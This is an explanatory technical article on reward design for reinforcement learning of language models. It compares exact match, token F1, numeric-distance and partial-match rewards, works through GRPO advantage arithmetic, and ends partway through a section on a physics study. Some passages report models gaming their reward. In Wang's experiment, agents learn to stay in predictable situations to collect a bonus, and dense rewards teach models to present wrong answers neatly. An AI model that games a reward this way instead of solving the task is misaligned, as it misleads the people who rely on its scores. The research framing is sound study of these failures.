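# Rewarding near-miss answers: token F1, numeric distance and partial matches in reinforcement learning for language models

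## How answers are scored and how the score trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on questions whose correct answers are already known. The model attempts a question, a short program scores its final answer by comparing it with the stored correct one (the reference answer), and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A binary reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. A graded reward can also take values between 0 and 1, so one wrong answer may score higher than another. Graded rewards are common in training for question answering and for search agents, which look things up before they answer, and they also appear in mathematics. Most published experiments use open models of roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results apply most directly to models of that size.

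The usual graded reward for text counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer. For example, the question "Who was the sixth president of the United States?" might have the reference answer "John Quincy Adams" and receive four answers that differ from it.

| Answer | Right person? | Exact match | Cover match | Word precision | Word recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President John Quincy Adams | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
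| J. Q. Adams | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| John Adams | no, his father | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Andrew Jackson | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exact match gives all four answers zero, although two of them name the right man. Cover match accepts one of those two. Token F1 gives each of the four a different score, but it scores the father's name much higher than the son's initials.

### Comparing the words

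Each of these scores starts with text normalisation, which removes differences that shouldn't affect the score. Hugging Face's *compute score*, the official scoring script for the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, converts both texts to lower case and removes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. "The Beatles!" becomes "beatles". The procedure is crude enough that "Jean-Paul Sartre" does not match "Jean Paul Sartre", because the script deletes the hyphen without leaving a space and produces "jeanpaul sartre".

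Exact match (EM) then asks whether the two strings are identical. A question may have several accepted forms of its answer, and *Beyond Outcome Reward*, a 2025 paper on search agents, writes the rule *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) for a whole set of them:

EM(a) = 1 if norm(a) = norm(a\*) for at least one accepted answer a\*, and 0 otherwise.

Cover match is more lenient and gives a score of 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere inside the model's answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the normalised strings character by character, so a reference answer of "4" counts as present in "1984".

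Token F1 measures overlap in both directions. (A "token" here is a whole word, whereas the tokens that a language model generates are often fragments of words.)

precision P = shared words / words in the answer

recall R = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

*ZeroSearch* (2025) and *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) both use the last form as a training reward for search agents. If the answer is "John Adams" and the reference is "John Quincy Adams", they share two words, the answer has two words and the reference has three, so F1 is 4/5, or 0.8. The missing word, "Quincy", distinguishes the two presidents, but the formula gives it no more weight than any other word.

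Scoring "Samuel Clemens" against "Mark Twain" shows the opposite failure. The two names belong to one person but share no words, so F1 is 0. The remedy within this family of scores is to list more accepted forms, compare the answer with each, and keep the best result. If the dataset lists both names, "Samuel Clemens" scores 1. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A question about the palace where Henry VIII was born has two accepted answers, "Greenwich Palace" and "Palace of Placentia". "Palace of Placentia" therefore scores 1, but it would score 0.4 if only "Greenwich Palace" were listed. The wrong answer "Hampton Court Palace" also scores 0.4, because it contains the word "palace".

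Token F1 is a poor measure of how close two dates are, because the number of matching words has no fixed relation to the number of days between them. If the reference is "13 May 1912", the answer "12 May 1912" matches two of its three words and has an F1 of 2/3. The answer "13 May 1812", a century off, also scores 2/3. "30 April 1912" scores only 1/3 against "1 May 1912", although the two days are consecutive. Wan and colleagues found such cases in the output of a real agent when they compared F1 with the verdicts of a model judge, a language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the reference. An answer that gave a composer's birthday as 3 June 1943 instead of 2 June scored 0.67, and so did one that gave a director's birth year as 1909 instead of 1911.

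Token F1 began as a way to grade answers copied from a passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced *SQuAD*, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a stretch of the text. They scored one human answer against the others and got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. They report that most mismatches came from phrases that one person included and another left out, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair scores 2/3, the same as the wrong date. When people copy from a passage they have understood, partial overlap usually means they differ about where the answer starts and stops, but a model that answers freely can reach the same overlap by naming the wrong thing.

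Implementations of token F1 differ in details that can change individual rewards. The SQuAD script counts repeated words, so "New York, New York" against "New York" scores 0.67, while the definition in Wan and colleagues uses sets of words and would give 1. AgentFly, a software library for training agents, gives yes-or-no answers 0 unless they match exactly, according to its documentation, *Question Answering Rewards*. It would therefore give "Yes, he was" against "yes" a score of 0, while the plain formula would give 0.5. Wan and colleagues also list "56,000" against "56000" as a correct answer with an F1 of 0. The SQuAD script deletes the comma and would give it 1, so the code used by Wan and colleagues evidently treated commas differently.

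Two other graded rewards are less common. A numeric distance reward falls as the answer gets further from the correct number. If the reference is 519 and the reward is 1 minus the relative error, "500" scores 0.96, whereas token F1 gives it 0. A partial-match reward is the share of parts in a multi-part answer that are correct, so "Benin and Togo" scores 0.5 when the reference is "Benin and Madagascar".

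### What a search agent does before it answers

All these rules apply to the last few words of a much longer text. A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine while it works. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that many later systems follow. The prompt tells the model to reason first, to write any query between a pair of search markers and to put its final answer between a pair of answer markers. When the model closes a query, the software pauses it, runs the search and adds the retrieved passages to the text. The model then continues, and can search again or answer. If it does neither, the software inserts a message that the action was incorrect and lets the model try again. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches its limit on actions.

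A rollout is one complete attempt of this kind, including the reasoning, searches and final answer. Song and colleagues give an example for the question "Who was president of the United States in the year that Citibank was founded?" The model first searches for the founding year and finds that it was 1812. It then searches for the president in 1812 and answers "James Madison", which matches the stored answer, "james madison", after normalisation.

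The scorer checks only that final name. Suppose the model had misread the founding year as 1820 and answered James Monroe, or as 1830 and answered Andrew Jackson. The mistake would be of the same kind and at the same step, but token F1 would give Monroe 0.5, because he shares a first name with Madison, and Jackson 0. Partial progress can also earn no reward. Another question in Song and colleagues asks when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died (20 June 1837). A rollout that correctly identified William IV but returned his date of birth, 21 August 1765, would score 0 despite getting the first half of the work right.

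Set-ups differ in what the agent can search. Jayadas and colleagues use a search tool that returns five passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Wan and colleagues let their agent search the live web and read whole pages with a second tool, for up to ten turns. Researchers usually take the questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, where answering requires linking several facts, and from the simpler Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

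Some rewards also depend on the rollout's format. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives the F1 score if the output follows the required format and −1 if it does not. Song and colleagues subtract 2 for bad format in the main stage of training. Jayadas and colleagues have one reward that gives 0.1 to a well-formed rollout whose answer shares no words with the reference. Jin and colleagues use exact match alone.

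### From scores to training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and multiplying these probabilities along a rollout gives the probability of the whole rollout. The model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over rollouts, is called the policy. Training shifts probability towards rollouts that scored well. The most common algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. One round of GRPO goes as follows.

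1. The policy produces a group of rollouts for the same question. They differ because the model picks each piece of text at random according to its probabilities.
2. The scorer compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives each rollout a reward.
3. The algorithm computes how far each reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that above-average rollouts become more probable and below-average ones less so.

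The quantity in step 3 is the group-relative advantage. For rollout i in a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Take a group of five with one correct answer and a binary reward. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 once and 0.04 four times, which average to 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2 and each of the others gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. (This is the population standard deviation. Wan and colleagues divide by G − 1 instead of G inside the square root, which would give +1.79 and −0.45.)

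*DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A good final answer therefore raises the probability of all the reasoning and queries that came before it, including the useless ones, and a bad answer lowers the probability of steps that may have been sound. For search agents, Jin and colleagues leave retrieved passages out of the calculation because the model did not write them.

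Two mechanisms limit how much each round changes the model. The first compares the probability of each generated token under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that produced the rollouts. Once the ratio passes a set limit in the favoured direction, the formula gives no incentive to move it further. Jayadas and colleagues set the limit at 20% either way. The second, used in GRPO as first published, subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model.

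Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 rollouts per question, Wan and colleagues use eight, and Jayadas and colleagues use five. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with many more samples per question than other methods, since the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the others in its group. Instead of the group average, PPO subtracts the prediction of a second network trained to estimate rewards. The plain REINFORCE algorithm that Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* subtracts nothing.

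The scoring rule affects GRPO only through the rewards, but changing it can reverse whether training makes an answer more or less likely. Suppose one of five rollouts on the sixth-president question ends in the reference answer and the other four each end in a different variant from the opening table. Their advantages are as follows.

| Final answer | With exact match | With cover match | With token F1 |
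|---|---|---|---|
| John Quincy Adams | +2.00 | +1.22 | +1.08 |
| President John Quincy Adams | −0.50 | +1.22 | +0.69 |
| John Adams | −0.50 | −0.82 | +0.54 |
| J. Q. Adams | −0.50 | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| Andrew Jackson | −0.50 | −0.82 | −1.60 |

Exact match pushes down the probability of two correct answers because of their wording, as strongly as it pushes down the probability of the wrong answer, Andrew Jackson. Token F1 fixes this error for only one of the two correct answers. It also introduces a new error by raising the probability of the rollout that answered Andrew Jackson.

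The formula gives the same advantages if every reward in a group is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. In one comparison, Song and colleagues gave +1 for an exact match and −1 for anything else. With those rewards, a group of five with one correct answer would still have GRPO advantages of +2 for the correct answer and −0.5 for each of the others. The same arithmetic applies when no answer is correct. Suppose the reference is "13 May 1912", one rollout answers "12 May 1912" and the other four share no word with the reference. The token F1 rewards are 2/3, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the wrong date receives an advantage of +2, the same as the correct answer in the earlier group. With exact match, all five rewards and advantages would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the question in that round.

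## The case for rewarding near misses

Supporters of graded rewards make two separate arguments for them. The first is that graded rewards can rank wrong answers. When a model rarely gets a question right, exact match scores nearly all its attempts 0, and this would happen even with a perfect checker. The second is that exact match rejects some correct answers because of their wording, while token F1 often gives them part of the credit. That argument would apply even if every group of attempts contained a correct answer.

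### Groups with no correct answer

GRPO learns nothing from a question when every rollout scores 0. If the model answers correctly with probability p and its rollouts are independent, a group of G rollouts contains no correct answer with probability (1 − p)^G. For a success rate of 2%, the formula gives these values:

| Rollouts per question | Chance that all score 0 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 90% |
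| 8 | 85% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 128 | 8% |

Groups of five are common in work on search agents. At that size, a question with a 2% success rate gives no signal about 90% of the time, and one with a 20% success rate gives none about a third of the time.

The average success rate over a training set understates the problem. Suppose a model always fails on half of its questions and solves each of the others 50% of the time, for an average of 25%. With that average, the formula predicts that 32% of groups of four will be all zero, but the true figure is 53%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found a similar gap when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The model's starting accuracy was about 25%, but 54.75% of the 800 groups of four that they logged in one run had no correct answer. Another 14.5% had only correct answers,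 which also makes every advantage 0.

Training can succeed despite this waste. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 32-billion-parameter model that learned competition mathematics from a binary reward with eight rollouts per question. Verma nearly stopped the run because about 70% of the training steps had a reward of exactly 0, but the model was improving steadily on the other steps.

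A graded reward avoids most all-zero groups because two wrong answers can be, in Verma's phrase, "wrong by different amounts". *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) includes an example question from its data that describes the footballer Clarence Seedorf without naming him and asks for the three clubs with which he won the Champions League. The reference answer is "Ajax, Real Madrid, AC Milan". Suppose five rollouts end as follows.

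| Final answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Advantage with exact match | Advantage with token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajax, Real Madrid, Inter Milan | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | +1.16 |
| Ajax and Real Madrid | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | +0.68 |
| AC Milan | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | +0.34 |
| Ajax | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Barcelona | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.68 |

Here the F1 ranking roughly follows how much the agent found out. The two answers with two correct clubs come first, and the answer with none comes last. The ranking is imperfect, since "AC Milan" scores higher than "Ajax" only because the club's name has two words. Training would still favour the rollouts that had identified Seedorf.

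Numeric distance works the same way. If the correct number is 519 and five rollouts answer 510, 500, 400, 50 and 5, exact match gives them all 0. A reward of 1 minus the relative error gives advantages of +0.98, +0.94, +0.48, −1.10 and −1.31. This assumes that a rollout that reached 510 probably did more of the working correctly than one that reached 5.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more formal way to see the benefit. They treat a reward between 0 and 1 as a series of pass marks. A rollout that scores 0.8 clears every mark below 0.8, and the expected reward equals the pass rate averaged over all the marks:

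E[r] = ∫₀¹ Pr(r > τ) dτ,

where τ is the pass mark. Exact match keeps only the hardest mark, and they point out that "exact success may be rare or unattainable". Lowering a single pass mark would make success more common, but training would then have no reason to prefer an excellent answer to one that barely passed. A graded reward uses all the marks at once, so a model that cannot yet reach the top one can still learn to clear lower ones.

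This reasoning assumes that answers with partial credit are steps toward the correct one. That was usually true in the tasks that Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested. In one of them, the model had to draw a box around an object in an image, and more overlap with the correct box meant a better answer. In question answering, "John Adams" gets a token F1 of 0.80 when the correct answer is "John Quincy Adams", but the two are different people, and a model that has settled on the first is not necessarily close to finding the second.

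Graded rewards can produce a signal where binary ones produce almost none. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares the two, scoring answers against a rubric (a list of criteria for a good medical answer) instead of by overlap with a reference. With a pass/fail reward, only 21 of 6,000 rollouts (0.35%) scored above zero. If those successes had been spread evenly, every rollout would have scored zero in about 98% of the groups of six. Some of the failed answers had rubric scores as high as 0.92 out of 1. With graded rewards, 62.2% of rollouts scored above zero.

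### A memory agent that never matched exactly

The clearest example using token F1 is *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studies memory agents, models that answer questions about long conversations held over many sessions. The researchers stored the conversation turns in a memory bank and retrieved the 60 entries most similar to each question. The model picked out the relevant entries, reasoned about them and wrote a short answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a single graphics card, which limited them to groups of four sampled answers per question. The reward was a score for the answer plus a bonus of up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

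He and colleagues first rewarded exact matches, as earlier work on memory agents had done with groups of about 128. The answer score stayed at 0.0 for several hundred training steps, so only the formatting bonus could make rewards differ between rollouts. After they switched to token F1, the answer score was 0.23 by step 5, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

This shows that token F1 gave GRPO differences to learn from where exact match gave none, but not that those differences favoured better answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns small differences into large advantages. If a group's standard deviation was 0.03, a rollout that scored 0.26 would have received an advantage of +1. Differences of that size can come from answer length alone. For example, a seven-word answer that contains a one-word reference answer scores 0.25, while an eight-word one scores 0.22.

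The final results are also inconclusive. He and colleagues trained models on three sets of questions and tested each model on two benchmarks. Training raised F1 by between 0.001 and 0.014, from starting values of 0.119 and 0.141. The model with the largest gains improved by 0.012 and 0.014, but its average rating from a model judge, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 3.27 to 3.22 on one benchmark and from 3.39 to 3.36 on the other. Changes this small may be noise. The study compared training data, and it doesn't report a final score for a model trained with exact match.

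### Larger groups and easier questions

Partial credit is one way to avoid all-zero groups. A researcher who wants to keep a binary reward can instead generate more rollouts per question, or train on questions that the model sometimes gets right.

Larger groups can make a large difference. With groups of four, Nie and colleagues raised their model's accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With groups of eight and the same binary reward, it reached 81.7% in the same number of steps. But larger groups take more computing time, because generating rollouts is usually the slowest part of training. Going from five rollouts per question to 128 means generating almost 26 times as many, and at a 2% success rate, only two or three of the 128 are correct on average. If the total number of rollouts is fixed, larger groups also mean fewer questions per step.

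More rollouts help less when the model cannot solve many of the questions. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 38,000 competition-style mathematics problems. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of them. The share of groups whose rewards were all equal fell from 62% with four rollouts to 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling of the number of rollouts removed only about a fifth of these useless groups.

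Another option is to change how the advantage is calculated. Nie and colleagues tried giving every correct rollout an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group. Training on an all-wrong group then lowers the probability of every answer in it, which leaves more for answers the model has not tried. With groups of four, this brought average accuracy to 73.8% without extra rollouts, though individual runs ranged from 64.6% to 90.1%. The method needs no measure of closeness, but it cannot favour one wrong answer over another.

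Choosing questions by difficulty requires extra rollouts, either during training or before it. The DAPO method generates rollouts first, discards every group whose rewards are all equal, and continues until it has a full batch. In Koyluoglu's experiment, DAPO reached 42.5% accuracy, compared with 40.2% for questions drawn at random, but it generated more than twice as many rollouts. Filtering the questions once before training reached 41.2% and added no rollouts during training, but identifying which questions to remove took about 304,000 rollouts.

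Filtering questions before training also discards some that would have become useful. Coelho and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter search agent with a binary reward and four rollouts per question, and they returned a question to the pool when all four rollouts received the same reward. About 20% of the questions later went from giving no signal to giving one, as the model began to solve some that had been too hard and fail some that had been too easy. By the end of training, returned questions made up about three quarters of the groups that gave a signal. Before reinforcement learning, the agent had been trained on 6,300 successful rollouts from a stronger model, which is another way to raise the success rate above zero.

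Supporters of near-miss rewards can reply that a graded reward can rank a model's attempts at a question it never answers correctly, which none of these methods can do. In another of Koyluoglu's experiments, a larger model wrote financial research reports and a judge graded them against a rubric. Only 1.1% of groups had equal rewards.

But having fewer all-equal groups does not guarantee a better model. Koyluoglu also tested a method that predicts which questions will produce mixed results. Across ten set-ups with different group and batch sizes, it removed between 55% and 96% of the all-equal groups, but the share it removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) does report a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems and relative performance across training checkpoints. This doesn't show that all-wrong groups caused the poor performance,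 because a weaker model gets more problems wrong anyway.

### Correct answers in other words

The argument about wording is older than GRPO. *DCN+* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2017) used token F1 as a reinforcement learning reward for a model that selected answers from a passage. It did so because standard training penalised answers that overlapped with the reference but were "sometimes equally accurate". If the reference was "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017", standard training treated "Warriors" as no better than "history", another word in the same sentence.

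Exact match often rejects correct answers when models write their own. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents and scored them with both exact match and a model judge. Its best 7-billion-parameter agent got 43.5% on HotpotQA by exact match and 63.6% according to the judge. If the judge was right, exact match rejected nearly a third of the agent's correct answers. On the harder MuSiQue questions, the two scores were 22.3% and 33.4%. When exact match is the reward, these errors also train the model away from correct answers, as in the sixth-president example.

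Token F1 is less sensitive to wording than exact match, as an experiment in *SanSi* (2026) shows. Under one training reward, a model's answers grew from an average of 2.6 words to 5.5, but a grader accepted about the same share of them, 37.0% before training and 37.5% after. Exact match fell by about 70%, from 32.5% to 9.6%, while F1 fell by about a quarter, from 39.5% to 29.1%. Under another version of the reward, the model wrote "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". That answer scores 0 on exact match and 0.8 on token F1.

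Wording may also explain part of the result with the memory agent. He and colleagues quote an answer from one of their trained models: "You have been using Spotify lately to listen to indie and alternative rock music." The reference answer was "Spotify", and the judge gave the response full marks. Exact match would give it 0, and token F1 would give it only 0.13, because just one of its 14 words is in the reference. A model that writes in full sentences can answer correctly and still never match a reference exactly, so the hundreds of steps at 0.0 don't prove that the questions were too hard.

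The argument about wording is therefore weaker support for token F1 than it first appears. It supports giving correct answers full credit however the model phrases them, but it doesn't support rewarding wrong answers. Token F1 gives the wrong "John Adams" a higher reward than the correct "J. Q. Adams". Researchers who choose F1 often present it as a compromise. *R-Search* (2025) calls it "moderately strict", and Wan and colleagues say that it rewards answers that are "substantially correct".

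### The reward in ReSearch

Chen and colleagues trained their agents with token F1 and a small payment for good formatting. Their reward has three cases:

- the F1 score, if the answer shares any word with the reference;
- 0.1, if it shares none but the rollout follows the required format;
- 0, if it shares none and the format is wrong.

The 0.1 is a floor, so an answer with an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.5, not 0.6. The floor helps mainly at the start of training, when the model still makes formatting mistakes. If none of five answers shares a word with the reference and one is badly formatted, the four well-formatted answers earn 0.1 and get advantages of +0.5, while the other earns 0 and gets −2. Once the model always follows the format, five answers that share no words with the reference all earn 0.1 and every advantage is 0 again, so any remaining signal has to come from differences in word overlap.

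The floor can also reward a wrong answer more than a long one that contains the reference. A 20-word answer that includes a one-word reference has an F1 of 2/21, or about 0.095, slightly less than a well-formatted wrong answer earns. Format also affects the reward only when F1 is 0, so an overlapping answer keeps its full F1 score even if the rest of the rollout is badly formatted. *MemSearcher* (2025) uses the same values but gives 0 to every badly formatted rollout.

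Chen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 19,938 MuSiQue questions, with five rollouts per question. Their best 7-billion-parameter agent scored 22.3% exact match on MuSiQue, compared with 8.7% for the best alternative of the same size. But none of the alternatives was trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from token F1 and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

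## The case for rewarding only correct answers

With a binary reward and an accurate checker, GRPO never gives a wrong answer a positive advantage, because wrong answers all score 0 and the group's average can't be lower than that. *MulFeRL* (2026) proves that, with this reward, the only effect of a GRPO update on a group with both right and wrong answers is to raise the probability of the correct rollouts relative to the wrong ones. However, *Learning from Failures* (2026) objects that GRPO penalises every failed rollout in such a group equally, even one that was partly right.

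A graded reward lacks this protection, because a wrong answer can score above its group's average when that average is low. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct, with rewards of 1 or 0.5 for success and −1 or −2 for failure. In one early batch, 18% of the rollouts were failures with a positive advantage. In a separate example from the paper, a failed rollout with a reward of −1 got a positive advantage because its group averaged −1.125.

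Critics of near-miss rewards argue that GRPO exaggerates small differences between wrong answers, and that those differences often have little to do with reasoning. Supporters want some wrong answers to become more likely because a group with no correct answer otherwise provides no training signal.

### How GRPO enlarges a slight overlap

Suppose five wrong answers earn token F1 rewards of (0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). The mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so GRPO gives the fourth answer an advantage of (0.2 − 0.04)/0.08 = +2 and each of the others −0.5. The advantages would be the same if the fourth answer were correct and the rewards were (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). GRPO therefore reinforces the slight overlap as strongly as a correct answer. An F1 of 0.2 can come from a single shared word, for example when the answer has seven words and the reference has three.

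*SAPD* (2026) gives the general proof. Multiplying all the differences in a group by some factor multiplies the standard deviation by the same factor, so the factor cancels when the differences are divided by the standard deviation. Most software adds a tiny constant, typically one millionth, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails only when the differences are about as small as that constant.

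Normalization enlarges partial credit mainly in groups without a correct answer. Rewards of (1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0) give advantages of +1.96 for the correct answer, −0.10 for the near miss and −0.62 for the rest, which is a reasonable ranking. But supporters want partial credit mostly for all-wrong groups, where no correct answer lowers the near miss's advantage. Reducing the near-miss reward from 0.2 to 0.02 would leave the advantages in such a group unchanged.

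Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this cancellation on agents of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, some of which did household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents were rewarded for finishing the task, and they also earned a small bonus at each step when their predictions of what they would observe next became more accurate. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were about the same size at all three weights, and the agents ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. They had learned to stay in situations that they could predict almost perfectly. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the bonus, but not above it. The experiment shows that giving a bad signal a small weight offers little protection under GRPO. It doesn't show that token F1 would cause a similar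 collapse, because agents could earn this bonus at every step without doing the task.

The harm from the division depends on what the small differences in reward measure. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. The division magnifies the noise when the rewards in a group are close together and noisy, but has little effect when they are sparse and accurate. Token F1 among wrong answers is closer to the noisy case, since a shared first name or a shorter answer can decide the ranking.

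Experiments with other graded rewards partly support this analysis. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that, with the division, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce similar advantages to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its test on open-ended tasks, the model improved faster without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested forecasting agents whose reward depended on the probabilities they gave. The division made their forecasts overconfident, but the outcome they rated most likely was correct about as often, so a distorted training signal doesn't always lead to fewer correct answers.

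### Algorithms that preserve the size of a near miss

Some algorithms related to GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how the three methods handle the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group mean, and DAPO changes which groups count. DAPO as first published still divides, so it doesn't solve this problem. RLOO, an older method, subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group, which gives the same result as Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor.

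Garg and colleagues propose CoRPO, which changes the algorithm to subtract the group mean or the lowest reward a correct answer can earn, whichever is higher. The table shows each method applied to the two groups of five above, with CoRPO's threshold for a correct answer set at 1.

| Method | Near miss worth 0.2 | Other four | Correct answer worth 1 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.00 | −0.50 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
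| Dr. GRPO | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| RLOO | +0.20 | −0.05 | +1.00 | −0.25 |
| CoRPO | −0.80 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

Dr. GRPO and RLOO make the near miss count a fifth as much as the correct answer, but they still reinforce it. CoRPO lowers the probability of every wrong answer, but by slightly less for the near miss.

CoRPO needs a threshold that separates correct answers from wrong ones, and token F1 doesn't have a good one, because it scores the wrong "John Adams" above the correct "J. Q. Adams". A threshold of 1 excludes every wrong answer, but it also penalises correct answers worded differently from the reference and never gives a positive advantage to answers that match it. The gains in the original experiment were also modest. After training on coding problems, the CoRPO model averaged 61.7% on mathematics against 60.2% for GRPO, but 65.5% on coding against 67.1%.

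Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also harm training that combines several rewards, as training for search agents often does. *GDPO* (2026) reports five runs in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools and earned separate rewards for correctness and format. With GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the correct format. Without the division, none did, and average accuracy fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.3%. GDPO's method, which standardises each reward separately, did better on both measures. But if one of those rewards were token F1, standardising it separately would enlarge small overlaps again.

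A binary reward avoids the choice. Its only values are 0 and 1, so the division changes how much one question counts relative to another but can't turn a near miss into a success.

### Rewarding the form of a wrong answer

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, argues that partial credit mostly changes how training treats wrong answers, and often for bad reasons. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images on physics problems. The binary reward was 1 for a correct answer, with a tolerance of 1% for numbers. The alternative, which Yang calls dense, started from the same 1 or 0 and adjusted it as follows:

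- +0.10 for putting a final answer in the required box;
- +0.15 for using recognisable units;
- +0.20 for writing a well-formed fraction in the working;
- −0.25 for violating conservation of energy or momentum, on problems with the necessary annotation.

The total could not exceed 1 or fall below −1. Yang defends the binary reward with three properties, labelled P1 to P3.

Yang concludes in P1 that partial credit matters only where it reorders rollouts, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. The dense reward changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs within groups, and 87% of those changes were between wrong rollouts. Yang's conclusion is slightly too strong, because the spacing of the rewards also matters. Rewards of (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.9, 0) rank three rollouts identically, but the middle one gets an advantage of 0 in the first case and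 +0.59 in the second.

P2 is that the new order among wrong rollouts reflects things like units and fractions, which a model can produce without solving the problem.

P3 concerns the contrast between correct and wrong rollouts. If a share p of the group is correct, a binary reward gives each correct rollout an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Partial credit that varies between 0 and Δ increases the standard deviation, and Yang estimates that the advantage falls to about

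(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p) + Δ²/12).

With Δ = 0.45, as in this experiment, the advantage falls only slightly, from 1 to 0.97 when half the rollouts are correct and from 3 to 2.75 when a tenth are. Yang also says the binary reward gives the largest possible variance in advantages, but dividing by the standard deviation makes that variance 1 for any reward that varies within the group.

Yang illustrates all this with eight rollouts on a problem whose reference answer is 19.6 newtons. Four are correct and four are wrong. (The dense advantages below follow from the formula; the paper prints slightly different ones.)

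| Final answer | Working | Binary reward | Dense reward | Binary advantage | Dense advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four rollouts) | varies | 1 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| 42.0 | units and a fraction | 0 | 0.45 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| 42.0 | a fraction, no units | 0 | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.83 |
| 19.8 | units, no fraction | 0 | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| none | rambling | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.59 |

The correct rollouts all earn 1 because the reward is capped, so the extra rewards create differences only among the wrong ones. The answer 19.8 came from an arithmetic slip, and its error of 1.02% was just outside the tolerance. It still earned less than either rollout that answered 42.0, so training with this reward would teach the model to present its wrong answers neatly.

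The example counts less against rewards that measure closeness. If the reward were 1 minus the relative error, with a minimum of 0, 19.8 would earn 0.99 and both answers of 42.0 would earn 0. The near miss would get an advantage of +0.76, almost as much as the +0.78 for a correct answer. Whether that would be good depends on how often close numbers come from sound reasoning.

Yang then compared the two rewards in training, using the same random seed and stopping both runs at step 60. A model judge scored the answers on four open-ended benchmarks. The last column shows how much the binary results varied across three seeds.

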